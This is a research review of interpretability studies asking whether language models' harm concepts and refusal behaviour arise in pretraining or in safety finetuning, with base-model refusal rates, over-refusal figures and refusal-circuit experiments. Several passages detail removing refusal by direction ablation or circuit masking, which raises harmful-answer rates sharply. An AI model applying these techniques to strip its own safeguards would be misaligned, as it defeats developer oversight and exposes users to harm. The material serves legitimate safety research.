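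Olmo 3's public checkpoints allow a more direct approach: measuring a representation repeatedly during training. Reblitz-Richardson did this at 25 points in the training of Olmo 3 7B, though for moral content rather than harm specifically. For each of three datasets of moral stories, fables and ethical judgements, he computed the difference between the model's mean activations on moral and neutral text. This gave three directions, and he treated the set of all their linear combinations as a "moral subspace".

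This subspace formed early. At training step 1,000, its cosine similarity with the final version was already 0.869, and by the end of pretraining it was 0.999. Supervised finetuning then turned the subspace by about 40 degrees, lowering the similarity to 0.757. Preference training and reinforcement learning did not turn it further.

The turn shows that finetuning can move a representation a fair way without replacing it, so a similarity below 1 doesn't prove that the refusal direction is new. But the refusal direction's similarity to the base model's direction for harmful against harmless prompts was 0.155, much lower than 0.757. Over 13 checkpoints in the last part of pretraining, the base model's direction settled into its final position while that similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, so more pretraining was not bringing the two together.

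The link between the moral subspace and harm is less certain. A probe for moral content was 100% accurate at every point measured, even at step 1,000, when the model had seen a tiny part of its training data. This suggests that the moral and neutral texts were easy to tell apart by their vocabulary. Because accuracy started at 100%, the probe also could not show any improvement with further training. Moral texts such as a fable about greed also differ greatly from harmful requests such as one for a nerve agent. The study shows that a broad distinction in subject matter forms early in pretraining and survives finetuning. This makes the first claim of the connection hypothesis more plausible but does not test it.

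### Adding toxic text to pretraining

Researchers can test whether concepts of harm come from pretraining text by changing the pretraining data. If these concepts do come from pretraining, adding harmful text should improve the model's representation of harm, and finetuning that depends on this representation should work better.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, began with a small artificial case to see why the amount of data might matter. They defined the entanglement of a feature as its greatest overlap with any other feature:

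entanglement of feature i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j,

where each v is a feature's direction. With an entanglement of 0.8, moving an activation one unit along the feature's direction also moves it 0.8 units along some other feature's direction, or against it. A network with more features than dimensions cannot avoid this altogether. For N features in M dimensions, the greatest entanglement is at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)). Their network had 12 features, each a repeating sequence of symbols, and only 4 dimensions, so the minimum was √(8/44), or about 0.43. They made some of the sequences rare and trained the network ten times on each mixture of data. The rare sequences started out more entangled than the rest. As their share of the data grew, their entanglement fell towards that of the other sequences, which was about 0.8.

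The main experiment used Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Li and colleagues pretrained it from scratch on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of 5%, training two models at each percentage. Each model was trained on between 20.1 and 25.7 billion tokens, which is very little by current standards.

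They then trained a toxicity probe on every attention head in the model's attention layers, using 8,960 statements from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset for detecting both explicit and implicit hate speech. People had labelled the statements as toxic or not. Implicit hate speech contains no slurs, so the probes could rely less on vocabulary than a probe that distinguishes bomb requests from recipes. Average accuracy was higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained with none, by between 0.67 and 1.18 percentage points (95% confidence interval). This average gain was small, but it was uneven across heads, and more heads reached a very high accuracy in the model trained with 4chan text.

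Li and colleagues also identified the 50 vocabulary tokens whose output vectors were closest to a probe's direction. About 6 were toxic words in the model trained on C4 alone, compared with about 11 in the model also trained on 4chan text. Both were base models with no safety finetuning, so this is some of the clearest evidence that pretraining alone can produce a readable representation of one kind of harmful content. The model trained on C4 alone also had this representation, but a weaker one.

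The researchers next tested how easily they could make the models less toxic. They gave each model the beginnings of texts to continue and scored the results from 0 to 100 for toxicity. For steering, they chose 30 attention heads on which the probes were accurate and shifted their outputs away from toxicity. They also tried supervised finetuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), using general instruction and preference data. The scores on ToxiGen prompts were as follows:

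| Treatment | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |
| Supervised finetuning | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model before any treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. Steering always reduces general ability somewhat, which Li and colleagues measured as the error in predicting ordinary web text. Strong steering raised that error from 2.62 to 3.23 in the model trained with 4chan text and from 2.60 to 2.88 in the clean model. But weak steering made the first model less toxic than strong steering made the second, with an error of only 2.65. When 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data, steering became less effective, though it still worked better than with clean data.

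The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to the connection hypothesis. DPO lowered toxicity by 22 points in the model pretrained with 4chan text and by 2.5 points in the clean one. Supervised finetuning lowered it by 12 points and 2 points, respectively. If finetuning built toxicity detectors from scratch, a better representation from pretraining would probably not have helped so much. The result fits the amplification hypothesis as well as it fits the connection hypothesis.

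Another possible explanation is that a model trained on a lot of 4chan text learns the forum's distinctive style as a single category. Finetuning could then suppress that style even if the model doesn't represent what makes a remark hurtful. The ToxiGen probes are some evidence against this, because ToxiGen's statements do not come from 4chan. Li and colleagues also measured only how toxic the models' text was, not whether the models refused requests. Insults are harmful as text, whereas bomb instructions are harmful because of what a reader could do with them, and a model might learn to represent the two quite differently.

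### Removing harmful text, or rewriting it

Removing harmful text from pretraining can make a model lose knowledge of a harm, such as the steps for making a poison. The model may also lose the ability to recognise the harm, so that it treats a question about the poison like a harmless one. A model can recognise that a request for a bomb is dangerous without knowing how to build one, but sometimes recognition depends on knowledge, as it did for the bleach and ammonia advertisement. The first claim of the connection hypothesis is about recognition, while a developer who wants a model to be unable to help with weapons cares more about knowledge.

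A low rate of harmful output does not show whether a model lacks the knowledge to fulfil harmful requests or recognises them and declines. Li and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Longpre and colleagues (2023), in which filtering toxic text from the training data made models worse at identifying toxicity and at most kinds of question answering.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried to keep the knowledge and strengthen the recognition. They had GPT-4o-mini score a sample of web pages for safety from 0 to 5, with 5 the most harmful, and used these scores to develop classifiers that could score a whole pretraining corpus. They then treated harmful text in several ways:

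| Ingredient | What it does with harmful text | What the model can learn from the result |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Removes it | Little about that harm |
| Rewriting | Keeps the facts and explains the risks | The facts, and that they concern something harmful |
| Refusal dialogues | Turns the worst pages (scores 4 and 5) into a harmful request and a polite refusal with reasons | Which requests people decline, and why |
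| Moral education | Turns those dialogues into articles | The same reasons, outside a conversation |
| Tags | Inserts a marker for unsafe content at random points | To predict where harmful content occurs |

The rewritten text alone totaled more than 100 billion tokens. In one example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were and why they happened. The refusal dialogues covered harms such as fraud, malware and harassment. Maini and colleagues replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" in these dialogues with various names and occupations so that the model would not tie refusal to one format.

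With all of these together, a model of 1.7 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 8.4% of attacks in safety benchmarks, compared with 38.8% after ordinary pretraining. The model's scores on standard tests of ability did not fall, but it refused harmless requests somewhat more often. Because the 8.4% measures behaviour, it could reflect either better recognition of harm or the model's practice at refusing during pretraining. Refusal dialogues pair harm with refusal, so a base model trained on them has already had a kind of safety finetuning, and it is not evidence of what ordinary pretraining would have produced.

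A follow-up by several of the same researchers, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to comparing the ingredients. They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. One group had the rewritten text and refusal dialogues from the start. The others started with only safe text, and the rewritten text and dialogues were added after 20% or 60% of the tokens, or not at all. Never adding them is pure filtering, which Sam and colleagues treat as equivalent to the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025).

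The researchers gave each base model the beginning of a harmful text and examined the continuation. With ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text produced the least safe continuations. The safest came from models whose training introduced the new material after 20% or 60% of the tokens. A model that was never trained on text about fraud can evidently still continue such a text, and it has not learned to steer it elsewhere.

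The comparison does not isolate recognition, although the result is what one would expect if filtering had damaged it. The model trained only on safe text also missed the refusal dialogues and the moral education, so it may have recognised harmful text but never learned to respond to it differently. The effect of timing is also hard to isolate, because a model that starts on the new material later sees less of it. Separating these explanations would require adding the rewritten text without any material that demonstrates refusal.

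The models also differed in general knowledge, as measured by TriviaQA. The model trained with the new material from the start answered 12.7% of questions correctly, and the one trained only on safe text answered 6.0%. Their averages over seven tests of ability were much closer, at 37.2% and 36.1%. None of the seven covers dangerous subjects, so Sam and colleagues did not measure whether filtering removed dangerous knowledge. Filtering out a single dangerous subject would be a different experiment, because a model could lack knowledge of that subject and still learn to recognise harm from the others.

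Sam and colleagues measured recognition directly, using linear probes on the final layer to distinguish safe from unsafe web pages. The probes performed better the earlier the new material was introduced, and the tags increased this effect. Because the texts were web pages rather than requests, the probes measured recognition of harmful content in general (the middle column of the table at the start of this section). The models that received the material earlier also refused fewer harmless requests from Alpaca, which suggests that they had learned to distinguish harmful from harmless requests more precisely rather than just becoming more cautious.

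But the safety labels for the probes came from the same scoring system that had decided which pages to rewrite or tag. A model pretrained to predict a tag for unsafe content will naturally have a direction that matches those labels. Ordinary web text contains no such tags. The models that Li and colleagues trained are closer to the case the connection hypothesis describes, because their training text from C4 and 4chan was unlabelled. A probe could still detect toxicity in these models' representations.

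## Whether models refuse before safety finetuning

The amplification hypothesis predicts that base models already refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones, though a model could represent harm without doing so. Even if the prediction holds, the base model's refusals may not depend on the same directions as the chat model's, because finetuning could create a new, stronger tendency to refuse instead of strengthening the weak one already there.

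### Base models that decline harmful requests

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench to three base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful instructions, and the corresponding chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless instructions.

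Many researchers had assumed that models learn to refuse only in finetuning. But the base models refused 48% of harmful instructions and only 3% of harmless ones, so they were not simply declining at random. The 3% is an average over three models, so no single model can have refused much more than a tenth of the harmless instructions. Kissane and colleagues later credited Qi and colleagues with an earlier, less prominent observation of refusals in the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B.

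The researchers then used 32 pairs of instructions to compute one refusal direction in each base model and another in its chat model, and applied both to the base model. Adding a direction raised the refusal rate on harmful instructions to over 88%, but also made the base models refuse harmless ones. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, ablating a direction almost eliminated the base model's refusals. Kissane and colleagues conclude that finetuning strengthened a mechanism these two models already had.

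LLaMA 1 7B did not fit this account. Steering could make it refuse, but ablation did not stop the refusals it already gave. Vicuna is a chat model built on LLaMA 1. Ablating LLaMA's direction in Vicuna did not stop its refusals either, but ablating Vicuna's own direction did.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* reports the same test for three more recent chat models, using 100 harmful prompts. The figures are the percentages refused:

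| Chat model | No ablation | Its own direction ablated | Base model's direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 1 | 95 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98 | 0 | 87 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85 | 4 | 13 |

Qwen, by far the smallest model, was the only one in which most refusals depended on the direction from the base model. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones. Ablating its own direction lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts only to 17%, so most of those refusals did not depend on the direction found by difference in means.

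Gemma 2 9B appears in both studies, and the results look opposite. The chat model's direction controls refusal in the base model, but the base model's direction hardly affects the chat model. Both can be true if the base model's direction consists mostly of other differences between the prompts, such as subject. Suppose an activation points exactly along the chat model's refusal direction r, and the base model's direction b has a cosine similarity of c with r. Ablating b leaves 1 − c² of the activation's original strength along r. For Olmo 3, where Reblitz-Richardson measured a similarity of 0.155, that is about 98%, so the chat model should go on refusing almost as before. The weak effect of b is therefore compatible with the base model already connecting harm to refusal, but it is evidence against the simplest form of amplification, in which finetuning strengthens the main difference between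 the base model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

Two other results suggest that finetuning does more than strengthen a refusal direction the base model already has. In Olmo 3's chat model, activations vary very little along the refusal direction, which ranks in the lowest tenth by variance, whereas the base model's direction is at about the 37th percentile. Finetuning apparently placed refusal in a part of activation space that the model otherwise barely uses. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) finetuned three base models in three ways, using safety prompts from the same source each time: on plain answers, on answers with written reasoning, and on preference pairs. Each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and away from the directions that the other methods produced. If finetuning only strengthened one existing direction,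 the three methods should have produced directions that were closer together.

### Assistant text in pretraining data

Base models may have been trained on text written by chat models, including refusals. Such text has spread across the web since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and developers also add it deliberately. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2 describes pretraining data written by earlier Qwen models, along with "high-quality multi-task instruction data". Less is known about Qwen 1.5, but Kissane and colleagues were surprised to find that its base version had no trouble with Qwen's chat template, which uses special markers to separate the user's turn from the assistant's. The most likely explanation is that its training data included the template.

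Filtering could have a similar effect. Google removed some unsafe text from Gemma 2's pretraining data. If the filter removed pages where someone asks for help with a crime and gets it, a larger share of the remaining pages with such requests would show a refusal.

A base model that learns to refuse from ChatGPT transcripts is learning from examples of refusal, like the models that Maini and colleagues pretrained on refusal dialogues. Its refusals would not show that text written by people teaches a model to refuse, though the amplification hypothesis could still describe how a developer's own finetuning changes the model.

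*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports on models whose pretraining data included added reflections on safety. Before any finetuning, attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time against the ordinary base model, and 2.92% and 1.01% against models trained with two versions of the reflections. Pretraining alone clearly changed the models' behaviour, but these figures measure harmful output, and an attack can fail without the model refusing.

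LLaMA 1 7B is the best evidence against the objection that base models refuse because their training data contains ChatGPT's outputs. It refused about half of the harmful instructions, even though all the web pages in its training data date from before ChatGPT's release. Pythia 12B, pretrained on a public text collection from 2020, also before ChatGPT, refused 13%, according to the discussion under *Base LLMs refuse too*.

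When refusing, however, base LLaMA 1 gave short, blunt answers, while Vicuna explained at length why a request was wrong. Steering LLaMA 1 with its own refusal direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call an "incompetent refusal", in which the model claims it doesn't understand the request or can't do it. LLaMA 1 was also a weak model that sometimes just repeated the instruction, so its age may not be the only reason it behaved differently. The Pythia result doesn't include a figure for harmless requests, so it doesn't show that Pythia refused harmful ones more often.

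The wording of the prompt also greatly affects how often a base model refuses. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contained only the labels "User" and "Assistant", and all of them when it began with Vicuna's introduction, which describes a chat with an assistant who gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". A base model continues a text as its characters plausibly would, and a polite assistant would plausibly decline to help with a crime. A character with a different label, such as "Henchman", might agree to help. Kissane and colleagues used the label "assistant" for all three of their models, replacing Gemma's usual label, "model". They did not try other labels, and they warn against reading much into the exact rates, because small edits to a prompt can change what a base model writes.

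Not every base model refuses. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) reports that the base version of OLMo 2 1B refused few of 60 harmful prompts, while the checkpoint after supervised finetuning and every later one refused nearly all of them. OLMo 2 1B has twice as many parameters as Qwen 1.5 0.5B, so small size alone does not explain the difference between the two models. By contrast, Nguyen and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen3 8B refused 17.2% of harmless prompts worded to resemble harmful ones, compared with 6.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.4% for Gemma 2 9B. Over-refusal on that scale is more typical of a chat model. Qwen3's pretraining data may have contained many assistant transcripts, which could explain the high rate, but the researchers did not investigate the cause.

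### Refusing and not knowing how

The incompetent refusals raise a problem for the amplification hypothesis even if the pretraining data is uncontaminated. A person asked how to launder money might say "I don't know how" because it is true. Such replies are common online, and a base model could learn from them that people often can't answer requests that require unusual expertise. Requests in harmfulness benchmarks require such expertise much more often than everyday instructions do. The model would then decline harmful requests more often than harmless ones without using any representation of harm.

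Testing base models on harmless requests for rare knowledge would help show whether they refuse because a request is harmful or because it is difficult. If a base model is as likely to say that it can't explain how to re-silver a telescope mirror as how to pick a lock, its refusals depend on difficulty rather than harm. None of the studies of base models includes this comparison.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, examined two kinds of refusal in chat models, those from ignorance and those for safety. They built 213 sets of four prompts with the same topic and form. In each set, one prompt asks for something unknowable, such as a fictional person's phone number, and another asks for something it would be wrong to give, such as a real person's private number. The other two are controls, which are harmless, answerable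 versions of the first two. For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the average activation on the corresponding controls from the average on the refused prompts to get a direction for that kind.

The directions for declining from lack of knowledge and declining for safety were most similar between a quarter and halfway through the network, where their cosine similarity peaked at 0.70 to 0.79. This held in three chat models and in versions of them that the researchers had trained further to refuse in both ways. The two kinds of refusal therefore have much in common. The directions differ more in the later layers, where the ignorance direction aligns with representations of uncertainty and the safety direction with representations of policy.

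They also trained probes to tell one kind of refused prompt from its controls and tested them on the other kind. Probes trained on safety refusals recognised refusals from ignorance with 80% to 86% accuracy. Probes trained on refusals from ignorance recognised safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy (guessing gives 50%). If the same holds in base models, learning to say "I don't know how" from web text would give a model little that identifies harmful requests. Finetuning could reuse the part that produces a refusal but would still have to supply most of what determines when to refuse, which would be closer to connection than to amplification.

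### Searching for a refusal circuit

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, make the strongest claim for amplification so far. They report that base models contain "refusal circuits", small sets of MLP neurons that can produce refusals on their own, and that safety finetuning gradually modifies these circuits. They find a circuit by learning a mask, a list of ones and zeros with one entry per neuron. ("Neuron" here means one output of one of the three weight matrices in each MLP.) If z holds the outputs of a weight matrix and m is its mask, then

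circuit: m × z  complement: (1 − m) × z,

with the multiplication done separately for each neuron. The circuit model keeps only the neurons marked 1, and the complement keeps only those marked 0. Attention stays intact in both. The model's weights never change, and training adjusts only the mask, to minimise

L = E(circuit, refusals) + E(complement, harmful answers) + 0.05 × S.

E is the usual next-token prediction error on the given answers to harmful prompts. S adds up the average mask value in each weight matrix, so lowering it removes neurons from the circuit. The mask values lie between 0 and 1 and are rounded when the model runs. The first term trains the circuit to refuse, the second trains the complement to comply, and the third keeps the circuit small.

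The circuits contained less than 1% of the model. The researchers tested them on harmful prompts from two collections that they had not used to train the masks, BeaverTails and HarmBench. The table gives the percentage refused:

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails: whole model | 48.0 | 35.2 | 15.6 |
| BeaverTails: circuit alone | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| BeaverTails: circuit removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
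| HarmBench: whole model | 55.4 | 61.0 | 35.9 |
| HarmBench: circuit removed | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| HarmBench: random neurons removed | 37.7 | 22.6 | 42.1 |

The models gave harmful answers to 33–48% of the HarmBench prompts with their circuits intact and to 88–91% without them. The Mistral column is not evidence about base models, because the appendices identify that model as the version finetuned to follow instructions. The researchers chose it because the base version did not reliably keep to the format.

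A more serious problem is that choosing which neurons to delete is a kind of training, so it can create a refusal mechanism that the original model lacked. Suppose four neurons push a model towards refusing (positive numbers) or complying (negative numbers) by 2, 1, −1 and −2, whatever the prompt. In the whole model they cancel out, and it refuses about half the time. If only the first two are kept, the total is 3 and the model always refuses. If those two are removed instead, the total is −3 and it always complies. The mask would then produce the 100% and 0% in the table even though none of these neurons responds to harm.

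To rule this out, the researchers would have to give the isolated circuit harmless prompts and show that it answers them. They report no such test in the paper or its appendices. They trained each mask on 100 harmful prompts, and the formula does not penalise a circuit for refusing everything. A model stripped of more than 99% of its MLP neurons could well reply "I'm sorry" to a request for a cake recipe. The number of prompts used for testing is also in some doubt. The appendix describes 50 BeaverTails prompts, which would make every rate a multiple of 2%, but the rates for the whole models are not.

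Removing the circuit is a better test, because the rest of the model stays in place. But the masks were optimised for this result as well, since the second term of the formula rewards masks that leave a compliant model once the circuit is removed. Removing the same number of random neurons left most refusals in place in Llama 3, but in Qwen it cut refusals from 61% to 23%, nearly two thirds of the effect of removing the circuit, and raised the share of harmful answers from 33% to 64%. Qwen's refusals seem fragile enough that many kinds of damage will stop them. The researchers tried only one random selection per model.

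The most useful evidence in the paper comes from the unaltered base models, which Yu and colleagues also ran on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and 200 unsafe prompts worded like the harmless ones. Llama 3 8B refused 55% of the HarmBench prompts but only 0.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B refused 61% and 5.2%, respectively. The base models therefore did not refuse merely because a prompt contained an alarming word. The unsafe XSTest prompts are a closer match for the harmless ones than the HarmBench prompts are. Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 64.5% of them, so it refused at most 35.5%, and some of those remaining answers may have been nonsense. Even so, a gap between 0.8% and roughly a third would be hard to explain by vocabulary alone. Both models date from after ChatGPT, so this is evidence about current base models and not about models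 trained only on human text.

### Many circuits in one model

The researchers followed the circuit in Llama 3 8B through the early part of safety finetuning by searching again at each checkpoint, starting from the previous checkpoint's mask. They measured overlap as the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in either. The overlap between neighbouring checkpoints fell from 0.98 at the start to 0.78 after 20 checkpoints. But several independent searches of the same checkpoint gave circuits with an overlap of only 0.26, which for two circuits of equal size means sharing about 41% of their neurons.

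That is far more than chance, since two random selections of 1% of the neurons would have an overlap of about 0.005. Something in the model leads different searches to some of the same neurons. But a search that starts from the previous mask will tend to end near it, so 0.98 is weak evidence of how stable the model's own mechanism is. The fall to 0.78 could come from changes in the model or drift in the search. Searching an unchanged model 20 times in a row, each time starting from the previous mask, would show how much of the fall is due to drift, but Yu and colleagues do not report doing this.

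They take the low overlap between independent searches as a sign that the model implements refusal redundantly. But if the model had several complete circuits, removing one should leave the others working, and in their experiments removing one ended almost all refusals. Every circuit may rely on the shared 41%. Or the searches may find different ways of forcing the model to refuse or comply, with only the shared neurons involved in how it normally refuses. Testing the shared neurons alone would help decide between these explanations, since they are the best candidates for a mechanism that existed before the search.

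Finetuning gives another way to test whether the circuits matter. Yu and colleagues trained models to refuse while changing only the weights of neurons in the circuit. If finetuning normally amplifies this circuit, changing it alone should be enough, and should work better than changing the same number of random neurons. With supervised finetuning of Llama 3, the share of HarmBench prompts that got a harmful answer fell from 50.3% to 5.7% when they trained the circuit, and to 18.9% when they trained random neurons. Averaged over four training runs per model, training the circuit also left fewer harmful answers than training random neurons, with 5.5% against 20.3% for Llama 3, 11.3% against 19.8% for Qwen, and 5.4% against 12.6% for Mistral.

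Training random neurons still produced about 70% of the improvement in Llama 3, so finetuning can install much of the refusal behavior through neurons that weren't selected for it. With preference training, Qwen gave no harmful answers on HarmBench whether the researchers had trained the circuit, random neurons or the whole model. Training random neurons also caused less over-refusal than training the circuit, with 8.0% of harmless XSTest prompts refused compared with 17.6%. These experiments show that training a circuit can strengthen refusal there, but not that ordinary finetuning does so when it can change the whole model.

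Llama 3's results on XSTest also suggest that finetuning the circuit did not simply strengthen a link from harm to refusal. Supervised finetuning of the circuit nearly eliminated harmful answers on HarmBench, but it only reduced them from 64.5% to 62.0% on the unsafe XSTest prompts. Finetuning the whole model reduced them to 50.5%. If the circuit passed on a general recognition of harm, strengthening it should have helped on both sets of prompts. The finetuned model seems instead to have learned to refuse requests that look like typical benchmark requests. The circuit alone does not explain the weak result on XSTest, because preference training of the same circuit reduced harmful answers there to 48.5%.

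### What remains of the connection hypothesis

The base-model results contradict one part of the connection hypothesis as Lindsey and colleagues stated it, at least for recent open models. Safety finetuning cannot have created every link between harm and refusal in Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 or Gemma 2, because their base models already refused harmful requests far more often than harmless ones. The evidence is much weaker for models trained only on text from before ChatGPT. It comes from LLaMA 1 and Pythia, which may have refused more because they did not know how to comply than because the requests were harmful. The base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku is not public, so nobody outside Anthropic can measure how often it refuses.

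A base model could refuse many kinds of harmful request without a general harmful-request feature, if it had separate weak links from explosives to declining, from fraud to declining, and so on. In the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, ablating a single direction stopped refusals across a range of harms, so the links must converge somewhere in the model. They might converge only at the point where the model is about to write "I cannot". That direction would then be a refusal feature, and the hypothesis's second claim, that the general harmful-request feature is missing before finetuning, could still be true.

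These results don't affect the other two claims, that base models have features for particular harms and that these features lead to refusal in the finished model. The evidence from directions fits a mixture of the two accounts better than it fits amplification alone. On this mixed account, pretraining leaves a weak and uneven tendency to decline, and finetuning adds a stronger mechanism for refusal that, in most of the models tested, hardly depends on the base model's direction.

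## Whether the general harmful-request feature is new

Some base models decline harmful requests, but they could do so without a general harmful-request feature. It is hard to establish whether finetuning adds one, because a feature can be "new" in several senses.

### Three meanings of "new"

Take a direction that becomes active in a chat model whenever a user asks for something harmful. Finetuning could have brought this about in three ways:

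1. **A new direction.** The base model did not use the direction for anything.
2. **An old direction in new circumstances.** The base model used the direction for something else, such as passages in which a character plans a crime, and finetuning made it active on harmful requests. This is feature drift.
3. **An old direction with new effects.** The direction was already active on harmful requests, but it did not lead to refusal. Finetuning changed how later layers respond to it.

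The connection hypothesis can be true only if the first or second possibility is. Under the third, the base model already has a general harmful-request feature, and finetuning only connects it to refusal. Lindsey and colleagues seem to mean the first when they describe "a new abstraction" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the second would also be enough if the direction did not previously represent harmful requests in general.

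Two measurements on the base model would separate the three:

| | Direction's activity on harmful requests | Direction's activity on other text |
|---|---|---|
| New direction | None | None |
| Old direction, new circumstances | None | Active on some recognisable kind of text |
| Old direction, new effects | Active | Little or none |

Both measurements require matching features across the two models. Two features can count as the same if they have the same direction, or if they are active on the same text, even if the direction has changed. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction for features in different layers of one model, and it applies equally to two models. Matching by direction can easily miss a new direction, because it describes everything in the chat model in terms of old ones. Matching by activity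 makes an old direction look like a new feature when it is active in new circumstances. Researchers have used both methods on refusal, and their conclusions differ depending on the method.

### Describing a chat model with the base model's dictionary

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, match features by direction. They trained sparse autoencoders on the base versions of six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each autoencoder had 65,536 features, used 100 of them to represent each activation, and was trained on 2 billion tokens of pretraining text. They then applied these autoencoders, unchanged, to the chat models.

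Galichin and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the activations a dictionary failed to reproduce. Moving from pretraining text to conversations made this about 5% worse, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. Dictionaries trained on the chat models did about 9% better with only a quarter as much training data, so the gap might have been wider with equal training. The Qwen dictionaries lost very little, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the many conversations in Qwen's pretraining data.

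A base dictionary might work on a chat model simply because finetuning hardly changes the activations. To test this, the researchers ran both versions of each model on the same text and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, typically 13% to 17% of them. On these tokens they calculated

explained ratio = (dictionary's error on the chat activation) / (squared distance between the chat and base activations).

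The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the dictionary's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. Of the dictionary entries active in either activation, only 10% to 50% were active in both. Galichin and colleagues conclude that finetuning changes which existing features are active and does not need new ones.

The ratio is a weak test, because choosing tokens where the activations differ makes the denominator large. Average error on ordinary text is also a poor check for a rare feature. If a harmful-request feature were active on one token in 10,000, a dictionary could miss it completely and its average error would barely change. The separate test on refusal therefore matters more.

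For that test they used Gemma 2 2B. They computed the chat model's refusal direction by difference in means, then looked for base-dictionary entries that were more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. They ranked the entries twice, once by their activity in the chat model and once by their activity in the base model, and took the top 64 each time. From each set they built the weighted sum closest to the refusal direction, allowing no negative weights. Finally they ablated each sum from the chat model on 100 harmful prompts and added it on 100 harmless ones:

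| Measurement | 64 entries most active in the chat model | 64 entries most active in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe answers to harmful prompts after ablation | About 10% | About 70% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts after steering | About 50% | Under 5% |

Without ablation, all the answers to harmful prompts were safe. Only five entries appeared in both sets. Galichin and colleagues take this as evidence that safety finetuning repurposed old directions, which would make the feature new in the second sense.

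Some of the difference between the two sets may come from how the prompts were formatted rather than from finetuning. The researchers put the chat model's prompts in its chat format and recorded the activation at the last formatting token, whereas they gave the base model the bare instruction followed by a line break. An entry that responds to the chat format together with a harmful subject could appear in the chat model's list but not the base model's because of this difference alone. Using the same format in both models would have removed this problem. The small overlap also does not show that the other 59 entries were inactive in the base model, since an entry that ranked 65th there would also be missing from the list.

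The difference in control over refusal may also be a matter of degree. With 16 entries from the chat model's list, the cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.37, about the same as with 64 from the base model's list. Galichin and colleagues report that the chat model's entries control refusal successfully only when at least 32 are used, and the similarity at 32 was 0.44. The base model's entries might also work if enough were used to reach that similarity.

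Galichin and colleagues do not label the 64 entries, and knowing what they respond to in ordinary text would be the most useful missing information. If they respond to explosives, fraud and other harms, finetuning has combined concepts of harm much as the connection hypothesis claims. If they respond to apologies, legal warnings or stern replies, finetuning has drawn on something other than concepts of harm.

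### The part of the refusal direction that is missing

The reconstruction has a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it captures 0.51², or 26%, of that direction's squared length and misses the other 74%. The match is still much better than chance. The best fit from 64 random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would have a similarity of about √(64/2304), or 0.17.

Ablating this incomplete reconstruction still worked about as well as ablating the true refusal direction. Much of the true direction may reflect differences in subject and wording that don't affect refusal, and the 26% may include most of the part that does. Alternatively, refusal may have a threshold, so that weakening the signal by a quarter at every layer is enough to prevent it.

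The missing part could have several sources. The refusal direction includes, with a minus sign, entries that are more active on harmless prompts, but Galichin and colleagues excluded these by selecting only positive differences and allowing only positive weights. Other pieces may be spread over thousands of entries that each contribute little. Only the remainder, which the base dictionary cannot express, could be a new direction. Galichin and colleagues could have measured it by fitting the refusal direction with the whole dictionary and then ablating whatever was left over, but they do not report doing so.

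Even a remainder of this kind would not prove that the direction is new, because a dictionary can lack an entry for something the base model represents. For example, in a 2024 experiment that Galichin and colleagues cite, researchers trained two dictionaries on the same chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Both had 32,768 entries and 400 million tokens of training data, but one was trained on general text, mostly from the web, and the other on chatbot conversations. It took more than 32 entries from the web-text dictionary to approximate the refusal direction better than a single entry from the conversation dictionary did.

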